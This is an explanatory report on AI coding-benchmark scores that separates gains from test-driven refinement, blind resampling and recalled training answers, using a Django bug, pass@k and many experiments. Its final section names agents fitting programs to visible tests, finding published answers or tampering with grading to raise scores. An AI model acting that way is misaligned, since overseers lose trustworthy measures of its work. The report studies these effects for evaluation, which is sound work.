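# Refinement and recall in the benchmark scores of AI agents: what repeated attempts add, and how to tell it from memorised answers

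## What are refinement and recall, and why does one score mix them?

Refinement and recall are two ways an AI system can reach a correct answer on a test. A system refines when it makes an attempt, runs or checks it, and revises it based on the result. It recalls when it uses material about that task from its training, such as the published answer. Researchers compare AI systems mostly by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks marked the same way for every system. On programming benchmarks, a system usually earns the point if its code works, wherever the code came from. A high score can therefore reflect skill at finding and repairing mistakes, earlier exposure to the test, or a mixture of both.

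SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software repairs, includes a bug in Django as task django-11099. Django is a widely used Python toolkit for building websites. It checks each new username against a pattern of permitted characters, and the pattern let through names with a line break at the end. The cause was the symbol `$`, which in Python's pattern language matches both the end of a text and the spot just before a final line break. The published fix replaces it with `\Z`, which matches only the end. The change has to be made twice, because Django has one validator for ASCII letters and another for all other alphabets.

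An agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act in several steps, might solve the task by testing its own repair. In an invented example, it corrects the ASCII validator, then writes and runs a short script that feeds "alice" plus a line break to both validators. The output shows that the other validator still accepts the name, so the agent makes the same change there, reruns the script, sees two rejections and submits. There is also a documented case of a model recalling a fix from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an exchange in which Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, was given only the task's identifier. The model reproduced details of the bug report and the fix word for word, including the line numbers of the change. If both were submitted as solutions, the agent's repair and the remembered one would earn the same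 point.

### Training and benchmarks

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first and longest stage of training, the developer feeds it huge amounts of text, cut into short units called tokens, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make whatever earned a reward more likely, such as code that passed its tests. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) covers these stages for models that write code.

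Public code makes up a good part of the training text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI model for programming. Its training data was 159 gigabytes of Python files, filtered from 54 million public repositories (project folders with their history) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tasks or solutions that were public before a model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to its data, may well be in that data. Researchers call this contamination. To avoid it, the Codex team wrote the 164 problems of their benchmark, HumanEval, by hand, because GitHub held more than ten repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone.

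They also argued for marking programs by running them, whereas earlier work had often compared their text with a reference solution. Many different programs can do the same job, and the team found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than right ones did. So they ran each program against a set of tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and counted it correct if it passed them all. Nearly every coding benchmark since has, with good reason, used this method, which doesn't take into account where a program came from.

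Each HumanEval task is to write a single function. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses whole repositories instead. The team started from about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) in 12 popular Python repositories and kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after the fix and kept only cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The system receives the issue text (195 words on average) and the repository as it stood before the fix (438,000 lines on average). It must return a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The human patch edits about 33 lines on average.

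Two groups of tests determine whether a patch succeeds. The fail-to-pass tests check that it fixes the reported problem, and the pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes that scoring is all or nothing, so a patch that fixes half the bug counts the same as no patch. A patch can succeed even if it looks nothing like the human one, and Jimenez and colleagues list this freedom among the benchmark's advantages.

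In 2023, the best model resolved 1.96% of SWE-bench. By February 2026, the best published result on the curated Verified subset was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark because of contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI reports that scores on a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired edition, reports that frontier systems now solve almost every task. Its protocol prevents agents from looking up the fix during the test, but a model may still recall fixes from its training, because the public repositories and their fixes are older than the models.

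### The refinement loop

A one-shot system gives a single answer without running it. An agent works in a loop, supported by software called a harness, which provides tools, memory and feedback and limits the number of attempts. Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes this agent harness from the evaluation harness, which assigns tasks and grades the results. A test of an agent measures the model and its harness together, so the same model can get different scores in different harnesses.

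Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle in OpenAI's current programming agent, Codex, which is a later product than the 2021 model of the same name. The harness first assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool, such as "run this command". If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command and appends the output to the prompt. The model then uses the whole lengthened prompt to produce its next step, perhaps a revised program. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and the agent submits the files as they are at that point. The weights stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent learns from its failures exists only in the prompt. The prompt cannot exceed the model's context window, so the harness compresses the history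 when it gets too long.

Execution feedback is the information that comes from running a program. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) separates information from after the run, such as outputs and error messages, from information about the program's intermediate states during the run. An error message may show which line crashed, but a wrong output shows only that something went wrong earlier, and the model must work out where.

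Having a model revise its own work through prompts alone dates from 2023; earlier repair systems needed a specially trained model. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model criticise and rewrite its own output for up to four rounds, without running anything. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) told the agent whether it had succeeded and had it write a note on what went wrong, which it read before the next attempt. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) had the model run its program, explain the code in plain language and revise it, until the feedback indicated that the program was correct or the turns ran out.

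Self-criticism proved less effective when the model did not run its answer first. Self-Refine barely improved results on mathematics problems, and Madaan and colleagues found that for 94% of the answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, reports that nearly all new systems base the criticism on an external signal such as execution results.

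For code, the obvious external signal is a test, and it matters a great deal which tests the agent can see. Visible tests are part of the task, and the agent may run its program against them any number of times. Hidden tests decide the score, and the agent never sees their contents. In the Self-Debug experiments on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, the prompt included one test and left out the other two. A program can pass the visible tests and still be wrong. *Planning-Driven Programming* (2024) found that such programs made up 44.4% of its own method's failures on HumanEval with GPT-3.5, a now old model.

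An agent that can see all the official tests can keep revising its program until it passes them. Shinn and colleagues argue that systems with such access cannot report their result as an ordinary success rate. Their own agent never saw the official tests and instead wrote up to six of its own per problem. Such tests can also be wrong. On MBPP, 16.3% of the programs that passed all the agent's own tests failed the official ones, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. On SWE-bench, agents can't see the official tests. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes how many agents therefore start by writing a script that reproduces the reported bug, as the script with "alice" and a line break does.

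### Counting attempts: pass@k

Models choose each token partly at random, so the same model can fail a task on one run and solve it on the next. Its success rate varies widely between tasks. On three example HumanEval problems in the Codex paper, the largest model's chance of passing in a single attempt was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task is correct, and pass@1 is the ordinary success rate. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI generated n attempts per task, with n no smaller than k, counted the number c that passed, computed

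pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and averaged the result over all tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one, so one minus the fraction is the share with at least one success.

If one of four attempts is correct and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs include the correct attempt, so pass@2 is 50%. The shortcut of computing 1 − (1 − 0.25)² from the observed success rate of 25% gives about 44%, which is too low because it allows the same failed attempt to fill both places in a pair. The estimator does not have this bias. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, any particular group of k attempts fails entirely with probability (1 − p)^k, so the expected share of groups that fail entirely is also (1 − p)^k. With many samples, the difference between the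 two methods is small. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), 50 of 200 attempts pass, and for k = 10 the shortcut gives 0.944 and the estimator 0.948.

A benchmark's pass@1 is an average, so very different models can have the same score. Suppose pass@1 is 30%. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on every attempt, five independent attempts will solve 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, of the tasks. If it always solves the same 30% of tasks and never the rest, it will still solve 30% however many attempts it makes.

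| How the 30% is spread over the tasks | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 30% chance | 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |
| One fifth always succeed, the others have a 12.5% chance | 30% | 39% | 59% | 79% |
| 30% always succeed, the others never | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The real Codex lay between the extremes. It solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. If each sample had had a 28.8% chance of solving any given problem, 100 samples would have been enough to solve practically all of them. A model would presumably solve a task almost every time, starting with the first attempt, if it had memorised the fix, but it would also do so if the task were easy, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the shape of the curve.

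Pass@k describes blind resampling, in which the model gets the original prompt again and sees neither its failed attempt nor any feedback. The formula does not apply to a refinement loop, where attempts depend on one another, and only experiments can show whether those attempts do better than the same number of blind ones. Pass@k also assumes that someone can identify the correct attempt. With 100 samples per problem, a further-trained version of Codex solved 77.5% of HumanEval when researchers used the tests to choose a sample, but 44.5% when they chose the one to which the model gave the highest average probability per token.

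An agent chooses which of its drafts to submit, and submits once. Its result normally appears as pass@1, even if it wrote thirty drafts during the run. A one-shot model's score is also called pass@1, though the model wrote only one draft.

### Levels of recall

Everything a model does draws on its training in some way, so "recall" needs a narrower definition. This report distinguishes four levels, with an example of each from the Django bug.

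At the most specific level, the model has the exact answer, which is the two changed lines and their line numbers. At the next level it has cues, for example that the username patterns are in the file `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, or that the file contains two validators. These cues show where to look, but the model still has to devise the repair. The third level is the known method, in this case that `$` allows a final line break and `\Z` does not, which any experienced Python programmer might know from a manual. The last level is fluency in the language, which is the ability to write valid Python and interpret its error messages.

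Researchers normally call only the exact answer and the cues memorisation, because those help with this task and hardly any other. A model that knows about `\Z` can repair the same mistake in a program written yesterday, and people would call that competence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) follow this usage in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, with no access to the repository, and human experts judged whether the replies contained details that the prompt had not yet given away. The experts recorded whether the model recovered affected files or symbols, the core logic of the repair, or actual lines of the patch or its tests. Files and symbols are cues, the rest is part of the answer, and general knowledge of Python did not count.

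The boundary is less clear in practice, because a method that a model has seen in only one repository is hard to distinguish from a memory of that repository.

Every round of refinement depends on the model's fluency and the methods it already knows. The line "second validator accepted the name" is useful only to a model that can connect it with the code and think of something to change. When Shinn and colleagues ran their method on a much weaker model, starchat-beta, it scored 0.26 on HumanEval with or without the loop. Madaan and colleagues suggest that self-refinement may work better where knowledge from pretraining helps the model check its own answer. This is a conjecture from a handful of tasks, but it fits the starchat-beta result. General knowledge from training therefore supports refinement, and only memory of the specific task competes with it as an explanation of a score.

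Even this narrower question is hard to settle from a finished patch, because the bug report may contain the solution. *Agentless* (2024) classified the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and found that some descriptions include the fix or the steps towards it, and that around half name the file to edit. The Django report seems to include its fix, because the text that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced for it already has the corrected pattern. An agent that submits `\Z` may have remembered the patch, worked it out, or followed the report's suggestion.

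Similarity to the published patch is also an uncertain guide to recall because correct repairs of a small flaw tend to look alike. *PatchBench* (2026) compared patches for security flaws with the developers' own and set a similarity of 0.75 as the threshold for memorisation. GPT-5.6 Sol alone, with the relevant code in its prompt but no feedback, exceeded that threshold on 8.3% of patches, and the same model in an agent harness exceeded it on 22.0%. The paper treats this as evidence of memorised patches. The harness may have given the model more cues for recall, but it also let the model read the repository and test its work, which could have led to more correct, and therefore more similar, patches without recall. A dissimilar patch doesn't rule out recall either. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found agents' passing solutions too different from the published ones to be word-for-word copies, but the agents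 could still have remembered where in the code to work.

We can sometimes tell recall from refinement because the model's reasoning contains information that feedback could not have supplied. In another Django task, django-14725, the hidden tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement does not explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning on this task that such a parameter was perhaps added around Django 4.1 or 4.2. The code it was given predated the parameter and it could not see the tests, so repeated trial runs would not have produced the name without a lucky guess.

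## How much does refinement add beyond simply trying again?

A model that can read its errors and revise its program nearly always scores higher than it did on its first attempt. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, measured this improvement for seven models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. If a program failed the benchmark's tests, the model received the problem, its program and the error message, and tried again, for a total of up to five attempts. The share of problems solved rose by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on a 257-problem edition of MBPP. The first two rounds of repair produced 76% to 95% of the improvement.

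Other models also improve most at the start. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a 2026 ICML paper, follows GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 through repeated revisions on four benchmarks in Python and Java. The first revision produced 53% of the total improvement in the share of tests passed. After that revision, this share was already 46 percentage points higher for programs the models eventually repaired than for those they never repaired.

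Some of these gains have little to do with debugging, because a second attempt that only fixes the answer's format scores as much as one that corrects the algorithm. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest gain on HumanEval, but it started at 73.2%, well below the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly because its written reasoning sometimes interfered with the software that extracts code from a reply. Flash at first failed all 50 problems that Arimbur took from LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems where a program must also read its input and print its output in a fixed format. After repair, it solved 16% of them.

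Models also repair some errors more easily than others. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, they fixed about 77% of the programs that had crashed on an undefined name, but about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, found a wider gap on the same benchmark with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, which fixed 50% to 67% of undefined-name errors and 4% to 24% of wrong results.

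The choice of problems can produce very large gains. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models 450 problems from the practice site LeetCode, picked the 32 that the models failed most often, and then allowed ten attempts with feedback. DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the 32 at first but 69% within ten attempts. It and o4-mini, which both reason at length before answering, kept improving over many rounds, while two models without that step soon levelled off. But a problem can get onto such a list through bad luck, for example if a model that usually solves it half the time happens to fail. The models would presumably have solved some of the 32 on a second attempt without any feedback.

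### Repairs and damage

Refinement can also break a program that worked. Suppose that a share p of the programs is correct before a round of revision, and that the model repairs a wrong program with probability r and damages a correct one with probability d. The round then changes the score by

(1 − p) × r − p × d

The better the first attempts are, the fewer programs there are to repair and the more there are to damage.

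*Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares Self-Debug, which revises a program using the results of running it, with Self-Refine, which revises without those results. Seven models used each method to revise the same first drafts on three Python benchmarks. Self-Debug raised the score in 16 of the 21 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 9.57 points, and left it unchanged in the other five. Self-Refine lowered the score in 16 combinations, by up to 8.07 points, and raised it in four. The models rarely broke a correct program with Self-Debug, but with Self-Refine they often broke more programs than they repaired.

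The damage can build up if the model keeps going. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) had two small models repeatedly look for and fix bugs in programs that people had submitted to coding contests, without tests or any record of earlier changes. The models regularly reported bugs in correct programs. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started from correct programs and rewrote the whole file each time, it damaged 16.5% of the correct versions per round. Starting from incorrect programs, it repaired 10.1% of the wrong versions per round. If these averages held for a batch of programs that was half correct, the share of correct programs would fall by about 3 percentage points in a single round. With small search-and-replace edits, the damage rate rose to 29.3%. Some runs ended in a cycle, with the model endlessly making and undoing the same change.

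Running tests prevents most of this damage, even when the model never reads the output, because the loop can stop as soon as a program passes. McAndrews turned off this stopping rule and let models keep revising programs that already worked. Each model broke between 14% and 62% of these programs, and almost every extra round did more harm than good. With the rule on, a model with 3 billion weights rose from 46.7% to 57.3% on HumanEval.

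### A placebo for feedback

The gains over a first attempt don't show how much the feedback contributed. In the earlier example, where each attempt at a task has a 30% chance of success, a second blind attempt raises the score to 51%. If the second attempt came with useless but harmless feedback, comparing the result with the one-shot score would make the feedback appear to add 21 percentage points. Medical trials have the same problem because some patients recover without treatment, so researchers give one group a placebo.

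Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, applied this idea to self-repair. The models were three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model from Alibaba, and the tasks were the 378 problems of MBPP+, an edition of MBPP with many more tests. Each model first wrote one program per task. Where the program failed, the model had up to eight retries under each of four conditions, which differed only in what Verma added to the original prompt:

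- **Blind resampling:** nothing.
- **Failure notice:** the failed program and a statement that it was wrong.
- **Test output:** the failed program, an input on which it failed, the expected result and the actual result.
- **Reflection:** the same as for test output, with an instruction to explain the mistake before rewriting.

The failure notice serves as a placebo because it looks like feedback but contains no clue to the mistake. Comparing it with blind resampling shows how rereading a failed program affects a model, and comparing it with real test output shows how much the information in that output helps. The table gives the share of tasks solved after up to eight retries.

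| Model size | First attempt | Blind resampling | Failure notice | Test output | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7B | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

The 1.5B model solved 214 of the 378 tasks at the first attempt. With test output, it recovered 46 of the 164 tasks it had failed, bringing its total to 260. An ordinary evaluation would report this 12.2-point gain as the benefit of feedback. With blind resampling, which means simply starting again, it recovered 69 and reached 283, which is 6.1 points higher than with test output. The bare failure notice also brought it to 260. The gap between the notice and blind resampling was too large to attribute to chance (p = 0.006) in a paired test, which looks only at tasks where two conditions give different results.

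Real test output did not improve on the placebo at 1.5B. It added 2.6 points at 3B and 0.8 at 7B, but neither difference is distinguishable from chance. At 7B, reflection scored slightly higher than blind resampling, but that difference was also within the range of chance, and reflection used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

Verma used some randomness in all retries, because a model that always chooses its most probable token would write the same program at every blind retry. The failing inputs in the test output came from the same tests that decided the score, which could have given feedback an advantage, but feedback still did worse than blind retries.

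Showing the model the output of its programs added little in this experiment, but running them was still useful. In every condition, the software ran each attempt and stopped when one passed the scoring tests. Blind resampling depends on this check at least as much as refinement does, because without it nobody would know which of the nine drafts to keep.

The rise from 56.6% to 74.9% could also include a few recalled answers. MBPP has been public since 2021, and each new sample gives the model another chance to reproduce a solution from its training data. Verma's design cannot distinguish these answers from new solutions.

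### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm from seeing a failed program to anchoring. A model shown its old program tends to make small edits, whereas a fresh attempt can start from a different idea. Verma measured how similar the text of each attempt was to the previous one, with identical programs scoring 1. Showing the model its old program raised the average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38 at every model size. Between 33% and 68% of these retries had a similarity above 0.95, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

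Distraction by long prompts is an unlikely explanation for the small models' results, because Verma found no clear effect from adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt. However, the test used first attempts, and a correct program for another task differs in more than one way from a wrong program for this one. The results with reflection give some further support to anchoring. Models copied themselves less often with reflection than with plain test output, and at 3B and 7B reflection was the best of the three conditions that showed the old program.

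The penalty for seeing the failed program was smaller for better models. Verma repeated the experiment with two DeepSeek-Coder models and with an uncompressed copy of the 1.5B Qwen model, since the main runs had used compressed weights. Across the six configurations, the penalty fell as the first-attempt score rose, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma suggests that models of every size stick to their first attempt about equally, but a better model's failed attempt is closer to a correct program, so sticking to it does less harm.

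Part of that correlation is arithmetic, however, because a model that solves more tasks on the first attempt has fewer failures and so fewer points to lose on retries. Dividing the penalty by the share of tasks the model failed on the first attempt removes this effect.

| Model | First attempt | Points lost with the failure notice, against blind resampling | Tasks lost per 100 first failures |
|---|---|---|---|
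| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17 |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

The four smaller configurations score about the same on this measure, and only the two largest models do better. Anchoring seems to hurt performance less as models improve, but the evidence for this comes from only two models.

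An earlier experiment with a larger model is consistent with this explanation. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems. They compared refinement with writing independent drafts, matching the total number of programs by counting each draft and each repair as one. With 10 drafts and one repair of each, GPT-4's pass rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent drafts. With 2 drafts and 10 repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent drafts.

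Repair did slightly better than simply trying again when GPT-4 repaired many different drafts, and slightly worse when it kept repairing the same two. Olausson and colleagues suggest that having more drafts raises the chance that one is close to a correct program. They also repeated the comparison with budgets counted in tokens, because a model uses tokens to explain its mistake as well as to write the new program, and the general pattern was the same.

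### Does the content of the feedback matter?

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) provides a partial counterexample to Verma's finding that real test output is no better than a placebo. The study used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights and only hard cases, which were 290 pairs of a model and a task where eight earlier attempts had all failed. Every condition allowed four new attempts, and a success had to pass both visible and hidden tests.

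Showing the models their failed code did harm here too. Blind resampling solved 25 cases that the models missed when they saw only that code, and missed 7 that they solved with it. Adding facts from running the program made up for this harm but brought no further gain, since code with facts and blind resampling each solved 26 cases. The content of the facts did matter, because code with facts solved a net 15 more cases than the same code with generic advice in the same layout. However, İşcan notes that this advantage reversed in a small separate sample. In a follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), a placebo without content led to passing programs in 12 of 40 hard cases, and real error patterns did so in 10.

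The two studies disagree about whether small models can use test output at all, but in both, refining with test output does no better than blind resampling at these model sizes.

Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, found one kind of guidance that worked better than blind resampling, in which the model simply tries again. A 7B Qwen model wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. When a program failed, their software sorted the failure into one of 14 types and added a fixed instruction for that type, for example that the program must grasp an object before lifting it. The model then wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Within five retries, it recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% under blind resampling. The advantage remained when both methods had the same number of tokens.

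But instructions meant for a different failure worked just as well (86.1% recovered), and so did a single fixed instruction per task. In a separate set of runs, Aphale and Singh put the fixed instruction into the first prompt, with slightly different wording around it, and first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. The instructions apparently helped because they were good general advice for handling cubes, whatever had gone wrong. The advice to grasp objects at the centre reduced recovery from 97.5% to 82.5% on a task where the arm has to hold a nut by its rim.

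Aphale and Singh also tried the usual form of refinement, in which the model sees its failed program and edits it. Recovery dropped to 21.4%, far below the rate for blind resampling. This again suggests anchoring, but the prompt also changed in other ways, so the drop is not a clean measure of anchoring's effect.

### Better feedback

Refinement may add so little partly because the model's feedback on its own errors is poor. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and had GPT-4 attempt repairs from their explanations and from its own. 52.6% of the repairs passed with the programmers' explanations, compared with 33.3% with GPT-4's. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were plainly inaccurate, against 7 of the programmers' 80.

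Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) studied this question on a larger scale in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* They paired thirteen open models of 1 to 120 billion weights, each as a student with each as a teacher. The student had up to ten attempts at a problem. After each failure, the teacher read the attempt and gave a hint, but was told not to reveal the answer. The problems came from Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics), Codeforces (programming contests), Linguini (language puzzles) and ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles with an unstated rule).

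The next table gives the average share of problems solved within ten attempts, with the gain over the first attempt in brackets. In the first condition, self-refinement, the student received only an instruction to revise its previous solution. In the second, it acted as its own teacher. In the third, it had whichever teacher gave it the highest score.

| Condition | Omni-MATH | Codeforces | Linguini | ARC-AGI-1 |
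|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | 43.9% (+20.7) | 52.8% (+17.8) | 12.0% (+7.6) | 18.2% (+11.6) |
| Self-feedback | 48.6% (+24.7) | 57.0% (+23.8) | 12.6% (+9.1) | 26.9% (+17.1) |
| Best teacher | 60.5% (+36.9) | 68.7% (+35.1) | 21.6% (+17.6) | 33.2% (+23.1) |

A student that retries without feedback still makes about half the gain it makes with the best teacher. Self-feedback adds another 1.5 to 6 points on average, but its effect varies widely. On Omni-MATH, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 34.4% to 62.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-120B's from 67.8% to 61.5%. The best teacher adds at least 10 points on every benchmark. This is strong evidence that good feedback can help, though some of the improvement must come from the teacher's own knowledge of how to solve the problem.

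The exact sizes are uncertain. The student in the self-refinement condition still sees its previous attempt, which may hold it back, so truly blind resampling might have scored higher. The researchers also chose each student's best teacher after seeing the results, and the highest of thirteen noisy scores tends to be a little too high. On ARC-AGI-1, the starting scores differ between conditions. At its first attempt, before any feedback, Gemma4-31B solved about 10% of the puzzles in the self-refinement runs and 53% in the self-feedback runs. For that benchmark, the gains in brackets are a better guide than the final scores, though they are uncertain too.

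Raw gains are also hard to compare between models, because a model that starts high has less room to improve. Cupiał and colleagues therefore report a normalised gain as well. With acc@K as the share of problems solved within K attempts, it is

(acc@K − acc@1) / (1 − acc@1)

which is the fraction of the initially unsolved problems that the model goes on to solve. On Codeforces, averaged over all teachers, GPT-OSS-120B rose from 68.3% to about 81%, a normalised gain of 0.41. Gemma4-31B started lower, at 57.5%, but reached 91.1%, a normalised gain of 0.79. The model with the better first answers was much worse at recovering from its mistakes.

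Differences of this kind between students explained about 80% to 96% of the variation in gains across all the pairs, depending on the benchmark, since a good hint helps little if the student can't act on it. Differences between teachers explained 1% to 13%.

Here too the gains came early. The second attempt brought 30.5% to 58.1% of the total gain over ten attempts, and the first five attempts together brought 70.8% to 86.8%. Blind resampling can produce the same pattern, so early gains do not show that a model is using its feedback, or that it uses the first hint better than later ones. A model that has a 30% chance of solving each problem at every attempt, and learns nothing in between, would make 31% of its ten-attempt gain on the second attempt and 79% within the first five, because fewer unsolved problems remain after each attempt. Both figures lie inside the ranges that Cupiał and colleagues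 observed.

### Larger models and agents

Most of these comparisons use small or old models, and some results suggest that refinement compares better with blind resampling as models grow. Arimbur compared five-attempt repair with five independent samples on HumanEval for four of the seven models. Resampling scored higher with the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B (79.9% to 76.8%). Repair scored higher with Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% to 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% to 86.0%). Both methods scored 92.7% with Qwen3 32B.

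The leads are small, though. For the 70B model the difference is four problems out of 164, or 2.4 points, while its first-attempt score varied by 3 points between runs with the same prompt. The repair runs also always chose the most probable token, whereas the resampling runs chose more randomly, so the two methods differed in more than feedback. Arimbur found that repair also used 11% to 54% fewer tokens. That seems to be partly because the repair loop stopped at the first success, while the resampling runs always drew all five samples. In Verma's experiment, where both methods stopped at the first success, blind resampling used fewer output tokens. In the robot experiments the difference between the methods disappeared with a larger model, a 32B Qwen, which recovered from the same 52 of 55 failures with and without guidance.

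*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* provides the closest evidence on frontier models. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were 36 times as likely to repair a failed program if at least one of their other first drafts for the same task had passed. Blind resampling can also solve those tasks. The models seldom recovered when every first draft had failed, which is where feedback would have to supply something new. The study did not compare repair and resampling at equal budgets, so it remains unclear whether repair reached the easier solutions faster than fresh drafts would have. But the results suggest that refinement and resampling mostly solve the same tasks.

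The paper also describes behaviour that looks like anchoring in these stronger models. For about 38% of the programs they never repaired, the models returned the same wrong program ten attempts in a row. This rose to about 49% when the prompt included the full history of earlier attempts. Including the history did not raise the overall recovery rate, and it lowered the rate on the contest problems from APPS by 7.5 points.

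These experiments still use short, self-contained programs. A model can rewrite one from scratch in a single reply, so starting again loses little work, and the prompt contains nearly everything the model needs to know. If an agent in a large repository has spent an hour reading files and reproducing a bug, a fresh start throws that work away. Its test runs can also reveal facts that are missing from the prompt, such as a second validator that still accepts a bad username. An agent that never looks at the code can only guess or remember such facts. Feedback should therefore help more in large repositories. It should also help more in programming languages that the model barely knows, where researchers can measure its effect by limiting the number of calls to the interpreter.

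The agent's harness also keeps adding failed attempts to the prompt, and smaller models got stuck under these conditions. A matched-budget test for such agents would compare one long run with several complete runs from scratch that together use the same number of tokens. The agent would also have to choose which result to submit without seeing the hidden tests. Blind resampling would then lose the advantage it had in most of these experiments, which used the scoring tests to pick the winning draft.

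## How can repeated attempts raise a score without a better solution?

Using the scoring tests to pick the winning draft is one of several ways to raise a score without writing better programs. An agent with many attempts also has more chances to get a wrong program past a weak test, fit its program to tests it can see, find the published answer, or tamper with the grading. None of these is genuine refinement, and they aren't recall either, because they can work even if the task was not in the model's training data.

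### Wrong answers that pass the check

Suppose an agent draws independent answers until one passes a check, such as a set of tests. Each answer is right with probability p. The check passes every right answer, but it also passes a wrong one with probability f. A single attempt then yields a right answer that passes with probability p, and a wrong answer that passes with probability (1 − p) × f. So the first answer to pass is right with probability

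p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so extra attempts make it more likely that some answer passes without making a passing answer more likely to be right. If f is 5%, the first passing answer is right 69% of the time when p is 10%, but only 17% of the time when p is 1%.

The next table shows what happens as the limit on attempts rises, with f at 5% throughout.

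| Attempts allowed | p = 10%: an answer passes | p = 10%: that answer is right | p = 1%: an answer passes | p = 1%: that answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% of tasks | 10% of tasks | 6% of tasks | 1% of tasks |
| 10 | 79% | 55% | 46% | 8% |
| 50 | 100% | 69% | 95% | 16% |
| 200 | 100% | 69% | 100% | 17% |

Some of the gain is real, since the agent solves more tasks than it would with one attempt. But on harder tasks, where an agent uses most of its attempts, the share of tasks with an answer that passes the check grows far more than the share the agent solves.

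Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect with the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the check. They then ran the passing programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more tests. The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs failed the larger test sets. GPT-4o's first answers were right more often than the passing answers of several weaker models, so no amount of resampling could bring those models level with a single attempt by GPT-4o. Much of the gap came from a subset of tasks with poor tests.

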